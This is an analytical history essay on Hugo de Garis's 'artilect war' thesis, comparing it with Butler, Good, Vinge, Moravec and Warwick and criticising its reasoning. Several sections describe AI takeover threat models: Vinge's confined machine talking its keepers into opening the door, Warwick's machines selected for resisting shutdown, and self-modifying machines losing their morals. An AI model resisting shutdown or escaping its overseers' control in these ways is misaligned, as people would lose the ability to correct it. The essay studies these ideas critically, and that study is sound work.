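# Hugo de Garis's place in the history of AI existential-risk thought

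## De Garis's first argument, 1989 to 1990

Hugo de Garis (born in Sydney in 1947) is an Australian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). Since 1989 he has argued that machines far more intelligent than people will become the main political issue of the 21st century, and that people may fight a war over whether to build them. He studied theoretical physics, moved to AI, and took his doctorate at the Université Libre de Bruxelles in 1992. He worked on artificial neural networks, using computers to evolve networks of simulated neurons by trial and selection instead of designing them by hand. From 1993 to 2000 he worked at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, where he aimed to build a billion-neuron artificial brain by 2001. He then moved to Starlab in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001, and later to Utah State University. After 2006 he worked at universities in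 Xiamen and Wuhan, where he had a grant of 3 million yuan to build China's first artificial brain. He retired in 2010.

De Garis calls a machine far more intelligent than any human an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He apparently coined the word, according to *Artilect*, a short dictionary note by Quinion (2000). Most writers now say "superintelligence", meaning a machine that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. They call the kind of danger De Garis had in mind an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. He thought that artilects might turn on humanity, and that humans might fight one another over whether to build them.

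De Garis first made the case in two papers. He addressed his fellow researchers in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), the first article in *AI Magazine*'s Vol. 10 No. 2, ahead of pieces on expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) and a column on a prize for the chess computer Deep Thought. He put the matter to philosophers in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which he wrote in May 1989 and published in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*.

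### Machines that nobody can vouch for

The argument starts from hardware. In the *AI Magazine* paper, de Garis predicts that within one human generation computers will have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons, and that within two, researchers will know how to use them in brainlike ways. In the 1990 paper he allows 20 to 50 years, which puts the artilect somewhere between about 2009 and 2039. His confidence rested on connectionism, the attempt to understand and copy the brain with networks of simple neuron-like units. He expected engineers and neurophysiologists to speed up each other's work, because physiologists could experiment on an electronic brain as well as on living tissue, and engineers could use what the physiologists learned to build the next machine. He offers thin support for his claim that a growing number of specialists took the prospect seriously, citing Donald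 Michie, David Waltz and himself.

De Garis next argues that an artilect could redesign itself. He points out that signals in electronic parts travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons. Genes would not fix an artilect's brain structure, and there would be no obvious limit on how many components it could add. It could run "Darwinian experiments" on itself, changing part of its structure and keeping the change if it succeeded. In his account, smarter machines would redesign themselves better and faster, until artilects saw humans as humans see mice.

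The procedure resembles the genetic algorithms de Garis used in his own laboratory. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's entry on his work, a genetic algorithm ranks candidate programs by how well they solve a problem, lets the best ones "breed", and replaces low-ranked programs with their offspring. In the laboratory a person decides what counts as doing well, but an artilect would have to judge its own changes. De Garis expects the top of its architecture to contain "givens", structures that no higher structure judges. If the artilect altered those, it is unclear by what standard the result would be better. Biology's only standard is survival, and he thinks it "just possible" that artilects would have no other. But survival works as a test only if failures die, and a newly made artilect might refuse to let its makers switch it off. He sees three ways to resolve this problem. The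 artilects could limit their experiments and stagnate, they could let new versions replace old ones, or their growing population could leave for space in search of resources.

Random self-modification is also why de Garis rejects built-in moral rules such as the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm human beings. He thinks a machine that changes itself at random to see what improves it may change its morals too. A correspondent later suggested writing respect for humanity into the lowest layer of an early artilect's software, so that each generation would copy it to the next. In his reply, reposted on a forum under the title *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?*, de Garis doubted that Asimov, writing in the 1950s, had much feel for what researchers now call complex systems.

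This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. A machine that cared about people and could foresee the effects of changing itself would have a reason to avoid experimenting on whatever made it care. Random variation threatens a machine's moral code only if the machine lets that code vary. De Garis bases his expectation that it would on the survival standard, which he offers only as a possibility. He also settles part of the question by definition, since he accepts that engineers will build totally obedient machines that show real signs of intelligence but does not call them artilects. Whether anyone would also build the self-modifying kind then depends on people, and his answer to that question is political.

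His conclusion about the machines themselves is fairly modest. An artilect's "moral circuits" might change until it felt no sympathy for humans, and in a shortage of materials it might decide to remove the hungriest of the inferior species. Humans would lack the intellect to follow the changes, he argues, so they could never be sure how artilects would treat them and could only wait and see. He notes that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms because they regard them as inferior, but he does not predict that artilects will treat humans this way.

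### Why a ban would fail

De Garis thinks a ban on machines that nobody can vouch for would need a world state able to enforce it everywhere, and he considers such a state unlikely within his 20 to 50 years. Without one, he expects military powers to argue that stopping is too risky because the other side might build smarter "soldier robots", and their funding may keep the research going until it is too late. Later writers call this an AI arms race, in which states or companies keep developing AI because each fears that a rival will get ahead.

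De Garis then asks whether a ban, if governments agreed on one, should last forever, and he expects people to divide over this. He writes that one could argue that humanity has a moral duty to begin the next major phase of evolution, and that holding back would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. He uses the name Cosmists for people who want artilects to be free to evolve as they wish, because he expects advanced artilects to leave this "provincial little planet" for the stars. He calls their opponents Terras (Terrans in his later work) because they want humans to stay dominant on Earth. He compares the two camps to the capitalists and communists of his own day. He later used the term "species dominance" for their dispute over whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species.

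De Garis does suggest a way to keep the peace. Spacecraft of the 21st century might carry whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences alone. But he acknowledges that the artilects might come back, and that they would easily overcome the Terras' defences. If an artilect built anywhere endangers everyone, no division of territory can satisfy the Terras.

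De Garis also proposes new institutions. In the *AI Magazine* paper he pleads for a world conference on the "artilect debate". In the 1990 paper he asks for a new branch of applied moral philosophy and for a skeleton world government within the next human generation. He thinks global telecommunications and an emerging world language might make the idea of such a government less naive than it sounds. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, one paragraph earlier, that a world state able to enforce a ban will probably not arrive in time. Perhaps he did not mean the skeleton government to have powers of enforcement, but then it could not enforce the ban either.

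De Garis bases the urgency of his argument on a comparison with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He writes that right after the announcement that the uranium atom could be split, very few of them thought hard about life in a nuclear age, or about a war in which billions would die. He wanted AI researchers to think about such consequences before their machines existed. He also acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because an atomic bomb is "totally stupid" and people control it, whereas an artilect could turn against people of its own accord.

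### From doubt to war

None of this shows that a war would follow. De Garis introduces the conflict between Cosmists and Terras, "taking on a planetary and military scale", with the words "I envisage". His only reason is that the Terras will see human survival at stake and resist whatever the consequences. That gives the Terras a motive, but someone unsure of a machine's attitudes can still think it will probably be friendly, and people put up with many dangers they cannot rule out. Before taking up arms, the Terras would have to judge disaster likely and believe that force could prevent it. De Garis does not estimate the probability of a hostile artilect. He also does not explain how the Cosmists would come to command armies, or why they would fight rather than give way or continue in secret.

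His remarks on the military make the difficulty worse. If each power builds artilects because it fears its rival, then every government with an army is building them, and the conflict is between states. A war between Cosmists and Terras would instead require at least one strong government prepared to give up the machines and attack anyone who does not. De Garis describes both conflicts within a page and never connects them. His example of capitalists and communists gives his argument little support, since by 1989 their rivalry had lasted four decades without a direct war between the superpowers.

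A more limited claim is still defensible. If a powerful group came to believe that a single artilect anywhere would probably end humanity, it would see exile and compromise as useless and might see force as reasonable. That is a good reason to take political violence over AI seriously, but far from enough to forecast a planetary war. De Garis's later book adds an argument for striking first and an estimate of the death toll, neither of which is in the 1990 paper.

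### What was new in 1989

Standard histories omit these papers. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, includes a short history that goes from the novelist Samuel Butler and the playwright Karel Čapek to the scientists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, then skips from Good in 1966 to the present century. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a fuller timeline of novel ideas up to 1993, which he called incomplete, and it also omits de Garis. The omission is fair for most of de Garis's argument, because others had made the same points before him.

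In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler asked what creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth", the question de Garis asked about the dominant species 126 years later. Butler's answer was machines, which people were improving every day. He expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, because machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Pessimists Archive nevertheless calls these successors hostile in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*. Despite expecting kind treatment, Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. De Garis's artilects modify and reproduce themselves, so they lack the dependence on people that led Butler to expect kindness from machines.

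The war in Butler's letter is between people and machines. Butler came closer to de Garis's idea when he reworked the letter into the novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in an imaginary country that has been through a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists". De Garis was therefore not the first to picture humans killing one another over machines.

The idea of a self-improving machine comes from Good, a British mathematician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". De Garis used the phrase "Ultra Intelligent Machine" in his 1990 subtitle, though he did not list Good in his references. Good thought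 that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. De Garis called the belief in docile artilects naive, because random variation may alter a machine's morals along with everything else. That argument has no counterpart in Good's definition, in which each machine designs the next. But Good did make a similar proposal to de Garis's plea for a conference. Muehlhauser quotes Good asking in 1970 for an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and hoping for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

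The idea of an AI arms race was also more than twenty years old. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), as Muehlhauser summarises it, the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself enough to take control of the planet. Cade argued the case that same year in more detail than de Garis would, and de Garis's remark about soldier robots adds little to it. Cade reasoned that a nation that had built a superhuman machine at great expense would want its advice on national policy. The advice would suffer if the government restricted the machine's information, but giving it unrestricted information would in effect hand it control of the country. Somebody would still build such a machine sooner or later, because a nation guided by one would soon dominate the others. Cade expected the major powers to have to choose between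 surrendering to "mechanical ministers" and submitting to nations that had already done so.

De Garis's own contribution concerns the politics of choosing whether to build the machines. In Cade's account, governments race for power and nobody wants the machines for their own sake. Good imagined opponents in 1970, but only as "Ludditeniks" whom the machine would first ridicule and later imprison. A few years before Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on superhuman machines, de Garis told AI researchers and philosophers to expect two human parties divided by their values. He also gave the builders a moral case that does not rest on any benefit to people, so a Cosmist can grant that artilects may end the human species and still think it wrong not to build them.

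## Four warnings compared: de Garis, Vinge, Moravec and Warwick

Over about ten years, de Garis and several other scientists told the public that machines would overtake people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988, a year before de Garis's first paper. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, followed in 1993, and Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, in 1997. All four expected machines to overtake people during the 21st century and thought this would be very hard to stop. They disagreed much more about how people would respond.

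### Why laws and walls would fail

Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credit Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) with bringing the term "singularity" into wider use. Vinge uses it for the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and people's models of the future stop working. He lists four routes: researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely coupled to their computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depend largely on hardware, and based on the hardware trend, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He allows that it may never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers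 believed, the computers of the day might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion.

Vinge's case against a ban goes further than de Garis's, which rested on the lack of a world state to enforce one. Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

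This argument is much stronger for the earlier steps than for the last one. If everyone believed that the last step would end the human era, there would be no advantage in taking it first, and frightened governments would have good reason to police one another. The earlier steps each bring a benefit, and none looks fatal. Two of Vinge's routes depend on ordinary improvements to networks and interfaces, and he remarks that the developers mostly do not recognise what they are contributing to. A government could in principle find and close a laboratory building an artilect, but it would struggle to identify which improvements to the Internet to forbid.

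Vinge also rejects confinement. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed holding such machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner in a house whose owners think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the owners, and over some years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. The prisoner has only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind running fast. He expects strong superhumanity to differ in kind, since speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight. The escape does require the owners to act on the advice, but if they ignored it, they would have little reason to keep the machine, and a rival who listened would pull ahead.

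Vinge thinks competition would defeat built-in rules in the same way. Rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so people would build the more dangerous one. This is a better reason to distrust Asimov's laws than de Garis's appeal to random self-modification, because it depends only on human buyers and generals wanting the more capable machine.

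Vinge recommends work on intelligence amplification, his name for raising human ability with networks, interfaces and implants, but does not ask for cuts in AI research. He thinks amplification is probably an easier route than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. His suggested projects range from chess tournaments for human-computer teams to direct links with the nervous system, which would help stroke victims even at 100 bits a second.

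Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer, but he admits in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that it does not. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. Vinge adds that people carry millions of years of deadly competition in them, so a mind built from nothing might be more benign. He therefore prefers amplification more because of who would succeed us than because of its safety. If he could choose, humans would become their own successors and would treat those who stayed unaltered kindly. He considers physical extinction possible and can imagine worse, such as minds of human ability serving as components in larger machines.

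### Machines as descendants

Vinge took his hardware estimates partly from Moravec. His list of sources includes Moravec's *Mind Children* but nothing by de Garis. Moravec agrees that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he accepts them because he thinks people pass on culture as well as genes. In passages from the book collected by organism.earth, he describes a growing stock of information held outside the genes, in brains, libraries and computers, which has so far needed people to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, the culture will evolve without human biology, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". He writes that the human race will have been usurped by its own "artificial progeny". He means "progeny" seriously, and in a 1995 *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean human extinction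 than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents' generation.

Children replace adults who would have died anyway, and they can have children of their own. The comparison with children leaves out that machines that displaced humanity would also end the human line. Someone who values human culture may find this acceptable, but the comparison does not address the concern of someone who values human beings themselves.

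Moravec's second argument does not depend on a feeling of kinship. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he asks why anyone should rush into an age of intelligent machines, and answers that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". Sooner or later, he argues, a deadly virus, an asteroid, the expansion of the sun or some other disaster will strike. A larger and more capable culture can deal with larger disasters, and larger disasters are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever".

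Some invented figures illustrate the reasoning. A culture that runs a 1 per cent risk of destruction every century has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and no chance of lasting forever. If growth halves the risk each century, the risks over all time add up to about 2 per cent, and the chance of lasting forever is about 98 per cent. The mathematics is sound, but the calculation should also include the danger from the machines themselves. If building them brought a 10 per cent risk at the start, a culture would have to weigh that against the risks from asteroids and a dying sun, which leave a great deal of time to prepare. The argument favours growth at some point but gives little reason to hurry. Moravec also counts a culture as surviving if it continues without people.

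Elon University also records his other remark on restraint, from 1995, that reversing the evolution of technology would make most people starve. That is a good reason to keep existing technology, but it has little bearing on whether to build new machines.

Moravec expects people to live beside the machines for a long time. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expects robots of human ability between 2030 and 2040, and companies that run without human labour. Voters would tax these companies and pay the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote. Each company's software would contain an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, with clauses that oblige law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws. Moravec (1999) returns to the prospect of retirement in *Robot*, where he calls intelligent machines "children of our minds". In its account of that book,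 The Futurist (1999) noted that people might end up like animals in a nature reserve, or pets.

The weak point in Moravec's position is that he relies on voters to keep control of the companies' software. He also expects the companies to study human psychology until they can steer customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", and people who are so easily steered are a poor safeguard.

Under Moravec's compromise, people who want to become machines would give up their legal standing as humans, including the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, and receive a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space. There they would mix with machines whose companies had failed, and the built-in laws would matter less and less as the machines altered themselves without direction from human voters. Moravec thus trusts Asimov's laws only where people can keep rewriting them. His view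 of space is close to de Garis's, but he expects decency to survive there even without the laws, because immortal beings would need good reputations to trade.

### Machines that resist the off switch

Warwick sees nothing good in machines overtaking people. His warning in a 1995 speech to the British Association, which promotes science, was fairly mild (Connor, 1995, *Machines 'could take over planet'*). He was much surer by the time he published *March of the Machines*. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article printed the day after the book came out, Warwick (1997) argues that people dominate other animals only because they are more intelligent, and that more intelligent machines will therefore dominate people.

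Warwick's account of how machines would gain power is more interesting. Firms automate because it is profitable. Andrew (1999), reviewing *In the Mind of the Machine*, the book's revised edition, explains that Warwick worried most about networks such as those that trade on the stock market, which pursue goals too fast for people to check each step. Armies have a stronger motive to automate. Warwick imagines a defence system that responds to an attack without human action. If the system is intelligent, it may decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy has a similar one, and the side with the more intelligent machine then wins. Neither side can safely switch off its own system, because that would leave it exposed. He adds that nobody can switch off the Internet either.

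In Warwick's account, some machines will modify themselves, and selection will favor those that become harder to switch off, because they will be the ones still running. No programmer has to give them a wish to survive. De Garis had seen a machine's refusal to be switched off as an obstacle to its self-improvement, whereas Warwick sees it as the trait that spreads.

The argument from selection is the best part of Warwick's case, and it answers one common objection. In *Just Another Artifact*, the AI researchers Bryson and Kime point out that a calculator outdoes people at arithmetic without wanting anything, and that people wrongly assume any intelligent system desires power. This objection weakens Warwick's comparison with animals but not his argument from selection. However, owners also choose which machines to keep, and where they can easily shut a machine down, they will scrap the stubborn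 ones and copy the obedient ones. Selection supports Warwick's conclusion only where owners depend on a machine too heavily to turn it off, as with his example of missile systems.

Andrew also objects that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it nearly true by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate. Andrew adds that a rebel group of machines would face humans and all the machines still loyal to humans, so a takeover is less likely than a contest between a machine and a lone brain suggests.

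Warwick's picture of life under the machines weakens his argument. In a chapter set in 2050, from which Fehlinger (1999) copied long extracts to a mailing list, machines castrate human labourers, work them for almost 16 hours a day from the age of 12, and burn them when they wear out at 27 or 28. The machines use people for work on rough ground and in awkward spaces. But according to Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants*, Warwick also argues that machines will soon be better than humans at everything. They would then have no use for labourers who need food and sleep. By contrast, Moravec's picture of humans as pensioners is consistent with his economics.

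According to the blurb of *March of the Machines*, Warwick urged an anti-proliferation treaty, a measure meant to keep machines below people. But he had doubts about restraint. In a London talk in April 1998, he called the AI race very difficult to halt, according to a report that Spudboy100 (2002) passed on to a mailing list. His other remedy was implants, as a way for people to keep up with machines if a treaty failed. He told the 1995 meeting that people would fall behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains", and he later had a chip implanted in his own body. By the time he spoke to Scientific American, he expected those who refused implants to become a "subspecies", comparable to cows.

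### Who fights whom

On five questions the four gave these answers, with de Garis as he stood in 1990:

| Question | De Garis | Vinge | Moravec | Warwick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the machines dangerous? | Random self-modification may remove any sympathy for people | They outthink their keepers, and competition favours the least restricted | They outcompete people, and grow without limit beyond Earth's laws | Superior intelligence, with selection for self-preservation |
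| Can anyone stop development? | Only a world state, which will probably come too late | No, even if all governments fear it | Hardly, and a culture that stops is less likely to survive | Very difficult |
| Who fights whom? | Cosmists against Terras | Rivals compete; he forecasts no war over the machines | Possibly the authorities against illegal converts; later, machines in space | States, through their machines; then machines rule people |
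| Is human replacement bad? | People will divide over it | Perhaps terrible; best if humans succeed themselves | No, the machines are descendants | Yes |
| What should people do? | Hold a world conference, begin a world government, perhaps send Cosmists away | Study amplification alongside AI | Tax robot firms, build in laws, send converts to space | Sign a treaty; add machinery to the brain |

Hal Finney, a programmer who followed these debates online, compared de Garis's and Moravec's views on war in August 1997, after *Wired* had interviewed de Garis. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) wrote that both men expected the machines' side to leave for space. Moravec thought the separation would bring a period of stability, in which the AIs left Earth alone while their skills matured. De Garis had proposed exile in 1990 as a way to keep the peace, but by Finney's account he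 now expected it to start the war, with the Terrans pursuing the Cosmists and trying to destroy them. The Cosmists would therefore need weapons of their own as fast as possible.

Moravec's own premises make his calm hard to share. In *The Age of Robots* he expects space to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", grants that activities there could threaten Earth, and suggests that the companies' police clauses might grow into a planetary defence. People on Earth who believed all this would know that their chances of winning a fight were best at the beginning. Moravec expects prosperity to remove most of the triggers of aggression, but the triggers he has in mind are crowding and want, not fear of extinction.

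Moravec also came closer to de Garis's conflict than Finney's contrast suggests. He wrote in 1993 that if governments outlawed the conversion of people into machines, some would do it secretly, "with potential for very ugly confrontations" when others found out. Humans would then be fighting each other over whether to make superhuman beings, but only on the scale of law enforcement, and Moravec mentions the danger to recommend a law that avoids it. In Warwick's wars, machines do the fighting, and the states behind them do not dispute whether the machines should exist. Of the four, only de Garis forecasts an organised war over whether to build such machines, although Butler's novel had already imagined one.

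De Garis also had the least support for that claim. Vinge and Warwick share his better argument, that competition defeats restraint. Vinge and de Garis disagree about what frightened governments will do. Vinge assumes that they will keep building because their rivals do, while de Garis's prediction depends on at least one of them deciding that destroying a rival's project is safer than matching it. Neither gives much evidence for his assumption, and a government might well do both, racing while it hoped to win and attacking once it expected to lose.

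De Garis also differs from the others in a way that does not depend on the war. Vinge, Moravec and Warwick mostly argue for their own views of what, if anything, should replace humanity, while de Garis treats the disagreement itself as the political problem. Critics could easily miss this difference. Bryson and Kime, for example, mention Vinge and Warwick and refer readers to de Garis's 1990 paper for a summary of fears about machines. The other three even fit into de Garis's scheme. Moravec, who would send the converts to space with a payment and his blessing, is close to a Cosmist. Warwick asks for a treaty, like a Terran, and then for implants, like the people de Garis later called Cyborgists, who want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. Vinge, who wants humans to be their own successors, also belongs with the Cyborgists.

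## The Artilect War and its critics, 1997 to 2012

In 1990 de Garis described two camps but did not clearly explain how they would come to fight. Over the next two decades he added a third camp, a reason for one side to attack early, a timetable and a death toll. According to Finney, he told *Wired* in 1997 that the race to build artilects would be one of the main forms of competition in the coming century, alongside a race in nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). De Garis (2001) set out the full scenario in a book-length manuscript, *The Artilect War*. He used the same title for a book in 2005 and a short conference paper in 2008.

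### How people would divide

De Garis expected the question of species dominance to push aside older political divisions, above all the 20th century's quarrel over who should own capital. As evidence that people care enough to divide over it, he cited his own lectures, which he ended by asking the audience to vote for or against building artilects. He expected about one in ten to vote Cosmist, but the result was usually close to even. He then described the war more vividly and gave more time to the Terrans' arguments, but the vote hardly changed. He concluded that most people, like him, were torn over the question, and that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

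Ambivalence could as easily make the conflict milder, since people torn between two positions are unlikely to fight for either. People who attend a lecture on artificial brains also don't represent humanity as a whole, and their votes there have no consequences for them. De Garis did not expect the split to last. Later in the manuscript, he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans out of fear, leaving the Cosmists a hunted minority. That minority might still start a war, but the lecture votes would have little to do with it.

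When he first thought about the politics of artilects, de Garis considered a third camp for people who would add machinery to their own brains. He decided against it, partly to keep his scheme simple. In 2001 he still mostly counted these people as a subgroup of the Cosmists, although several readers had written that he gave them too little weight. By 2008, the conference paper *The Artilect War* treated them as a camp equal to the other two, under the name "Cyborgs", which later became "Cyborgists". They want to become gods themselves instead of watching someone else build gods, and some of them argue that if everyone converted, nobody would be left to fight.

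De Garis thinks this would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate. To show how quickly a gap would open, he estimates that the brain handles about 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second, from 10<sup>15</sup> connections at 10 bits each. A few cubic centimetres of circuitry that stored one bit on each atom might handle 10<sup>39</sup>. The biological part of such a brain would contribute almost nothing, so he writes that a mother who gave her baby such an implant would in effect have "killed" it. The calculation concerns switching speed, and he acknowledges elsewhere that speed and size do not amount to intelligence. More important for the war, implants could be too small to see, so Terrans would not know which of their neighbours had converted. De Garis therefore expects the Cyborgists to bring the fighting closer.

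### Striking before the machines exist

De Garis's most important addition is an argument about timing. He gives the Terrans at least an even chance in a war against the Cosmists, who are human, but no chance against advanced artilects. He therefore concludes that the Terrans will have to attack preventively, before such machines exist, and calls this a "first strike". The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm themselves in advance and hit back at once. In the 2008 version, the Terrans begin by seizing control of a world government and ordering a purge meant to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgists.

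In de Garis's 1990 account, the Terrans had a motive for violence but no reason to hurry. The new argument gives them a reason to hurry and explains why people would fight each other rather than the machines. In an interview with Bayley for the technology site Motherboard, de Garis rejected the *Terminator* scenario because he thought people would become alarmed before the machines became very smart.

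The argument for a Terran strike is much weaker if the Cosmists are armed and ready, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that a strike would kill 5 million Cosmists and end the danger. Counting only people now living, the strike saves lives on average if it removes a risk of extermination greater than 1 in 1,600. But if the Cosmists are armed and the war kills 4 billion, the risk has to be greater than 1 in 2. De Garis predicts both that the Terrans will plan for millions of deaths and that the war will kill billions. Terrans who knew the Cosmists were ready might prefer inspections, sabotage or a deal.

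De Garis's partial answer is that humanity is more likely to survive a war among humans than an attack by artilects, and anyone who counts all future generations might accept enormous losses to keep the species going. This could persuade people already nearly certain that artilects would kill everyone, but de Garis himself is not certain, and he expects people to start killing over the mere possibility.

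The 2001 manuscript also deals with a confusion in the 1990 paper, where states raced each other to build artilects while Cosmists and Terrans fought over whether to build them. In the manuscript, the race comes first, with the United States and China competing over soldier robots and companies selling ever smarter household machines. Then a serious failure, such as a robot poisoning its owners or a weapons network slipping out of control, leads the public to demand a ban. Some countries hold out, perhaps including Japan, whose economy de Garis expects to depend on robots, and the others may impose an embargo on them. Eventually, every government probably becomes Terran.

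In one speculative scenario among many that de Garis offers, the Cosmists go underground, and a few hundred of them move to an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order. There they build artilects and a weapon, perhaps a plague of molecular machines that destroys human brains. The war begins when people on Earth find out. De Garis thinks there could be several such wars before the Cosmists win.

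The order of events makes sense, but the details conflict with other things de Garis says. In 2008 he describes Cosmism as entrenched in the rival defence ministries, because neither can let the other get ahead. In his scenario, a few accidents would have to overcome that pressure in every major power. The asteroid plot also requires a few hundred fugitives to develop better weapons than the rest of humanity. Yet he rejects the idea that Cosmists could escape into deep space, because billions of Terrans would out-invent them and hunt them down.

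He put rough dates on most of the stages, nearly all of them in 2001:

| Stage | De Garis's date |
|---|---|
| Intellectuals debate whether to build artilects | 2000 to 2010 |
| Artificial brains become an industry | On its feet by 2010, thriving by 2020 |
| Computers store one bit on one atom | About 2020 |
| Nanotechnology matures | 2020 to 2030 |
| First "interestingly" intelligent machines | Not before 2030 |
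| World government (2008 paper) | Likely by mid-century |
| Machines reach human level | Probably after 2050 |
| War | Second half of the century, probably late |

In 1990 de Garis estimated that building an artilect would take 20 to 50 years, but by 2001 he doubted that machines would reach even human-level intelligence within 50 years. The longer timeline fits his forecast of war, because political parties and secret armies would need time to form.

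### From 200 million deaths to billions

"Gigadeath" is de Garis's word for deaths counted in billions. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), an essay for Ray Kurzweil's website, starts from the roughly 200 million people who, by his count, died for political reasons in the 20th century, in wars, purges and genocides. He gets to billions by extending that trend to the late 21st century and assuming the weapons of that time.

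The figure of 200 million cannot produce this result by itself, because it covers only one century and a trend needs at least two points. In 2008, when his count for the century had risen to about 300 million, de Garis published a graph of deaths in individual wars instead. It shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. Between 1815 and 1945, the toll of the largest wars therefore grew 50 to 100 times, or by 3 to 3.6 per cent a year. At that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people, and the upper figure is about twice the number of people now alive.

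De Garis's figures do lead to billions of deaths, but only if the growth in war deaths is exponential. A straight line drawn from the Napoleonic Wars through the Second World War gives between 100 and 210 million deaths in 2090. Three wars are too few to show whether the growth is linear or exponential. He also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, as many as he gives for the First World War. With that war on the graph, the rise looks much less regular. No war since 1945 has come near the toll of the Second World War.

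The assumption about weapons is easier to defend than the trend. A war fought with large nuclear arsenals or engineered plagues could plausibly kill billions, regardless of the death tolls of earlier wars. But de Garis calls gigadeath the typical toll of any major war late in the century, so his estimate concerns how deadly such a war might be and has no bearing on whether people will fight one over artilects.

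### Why he kept building

De Garis wrote all this while running laboratories where he tried to build artificial brains. For about ten years he presented both sides without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for expecting everyone else to choose. He then came out as a Cosmist, though not a complete one, and he describes himself as Terran in public and Cosmist in private. He writes that a complete Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work.

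He explains his choice with a story. A visitor with godlike powers comes to Earth 3 billion years ago and alters the bacteria so they can never evolve into anything larger. This spares the bacteria from being eaten by animals, but it also means that Einstein and Beethoven never exist. De Garis thinks that refusing to build artilects would be a similar loss, and that people are too limited to see what they would be missing. In the essay he values one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings, and he acknowledges that this sounds monstrous.

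The story is a fair reminder that a species may be a poor judge of what could come after it. But unlike the bacteria that are eaten, people can object to being killed. The story also does not show that artilects would make or feel anything worth having. De Garis's figure for an artilect's worth is close to his estimate of how much more information it could process than a person, and he gives no reason why worth should increase with processing.

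His case for continuing the research in the meantime was more practical. He thought that for about 30 years brain-like computers would clean houses, teach children and make the world richer, and would be too limited to threaten anyone. He therefore considered it premature to stop the research in 2001, and enough to warn people early so that they could decide before the machines became dangerous.

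This plan fits badly with his own forecast. He expects artificial brains to become the world's largest industry and says it will be very hard to stop by then. Every useful product adds to the groups that will later resist a ban, so if people are to have a real choice, they should make it early.

De Garis seems genuinely distressed by the possible consequences of his work. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he dreaded being remembered as the "father of gigadeath". In the manuscript he asks himself whether he would continue his work if he were certain that it would lead to billions of deaths. Part of him would, but part of him finds the idea repulsive, and he does not resolve the conflict.

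### Objections and replies

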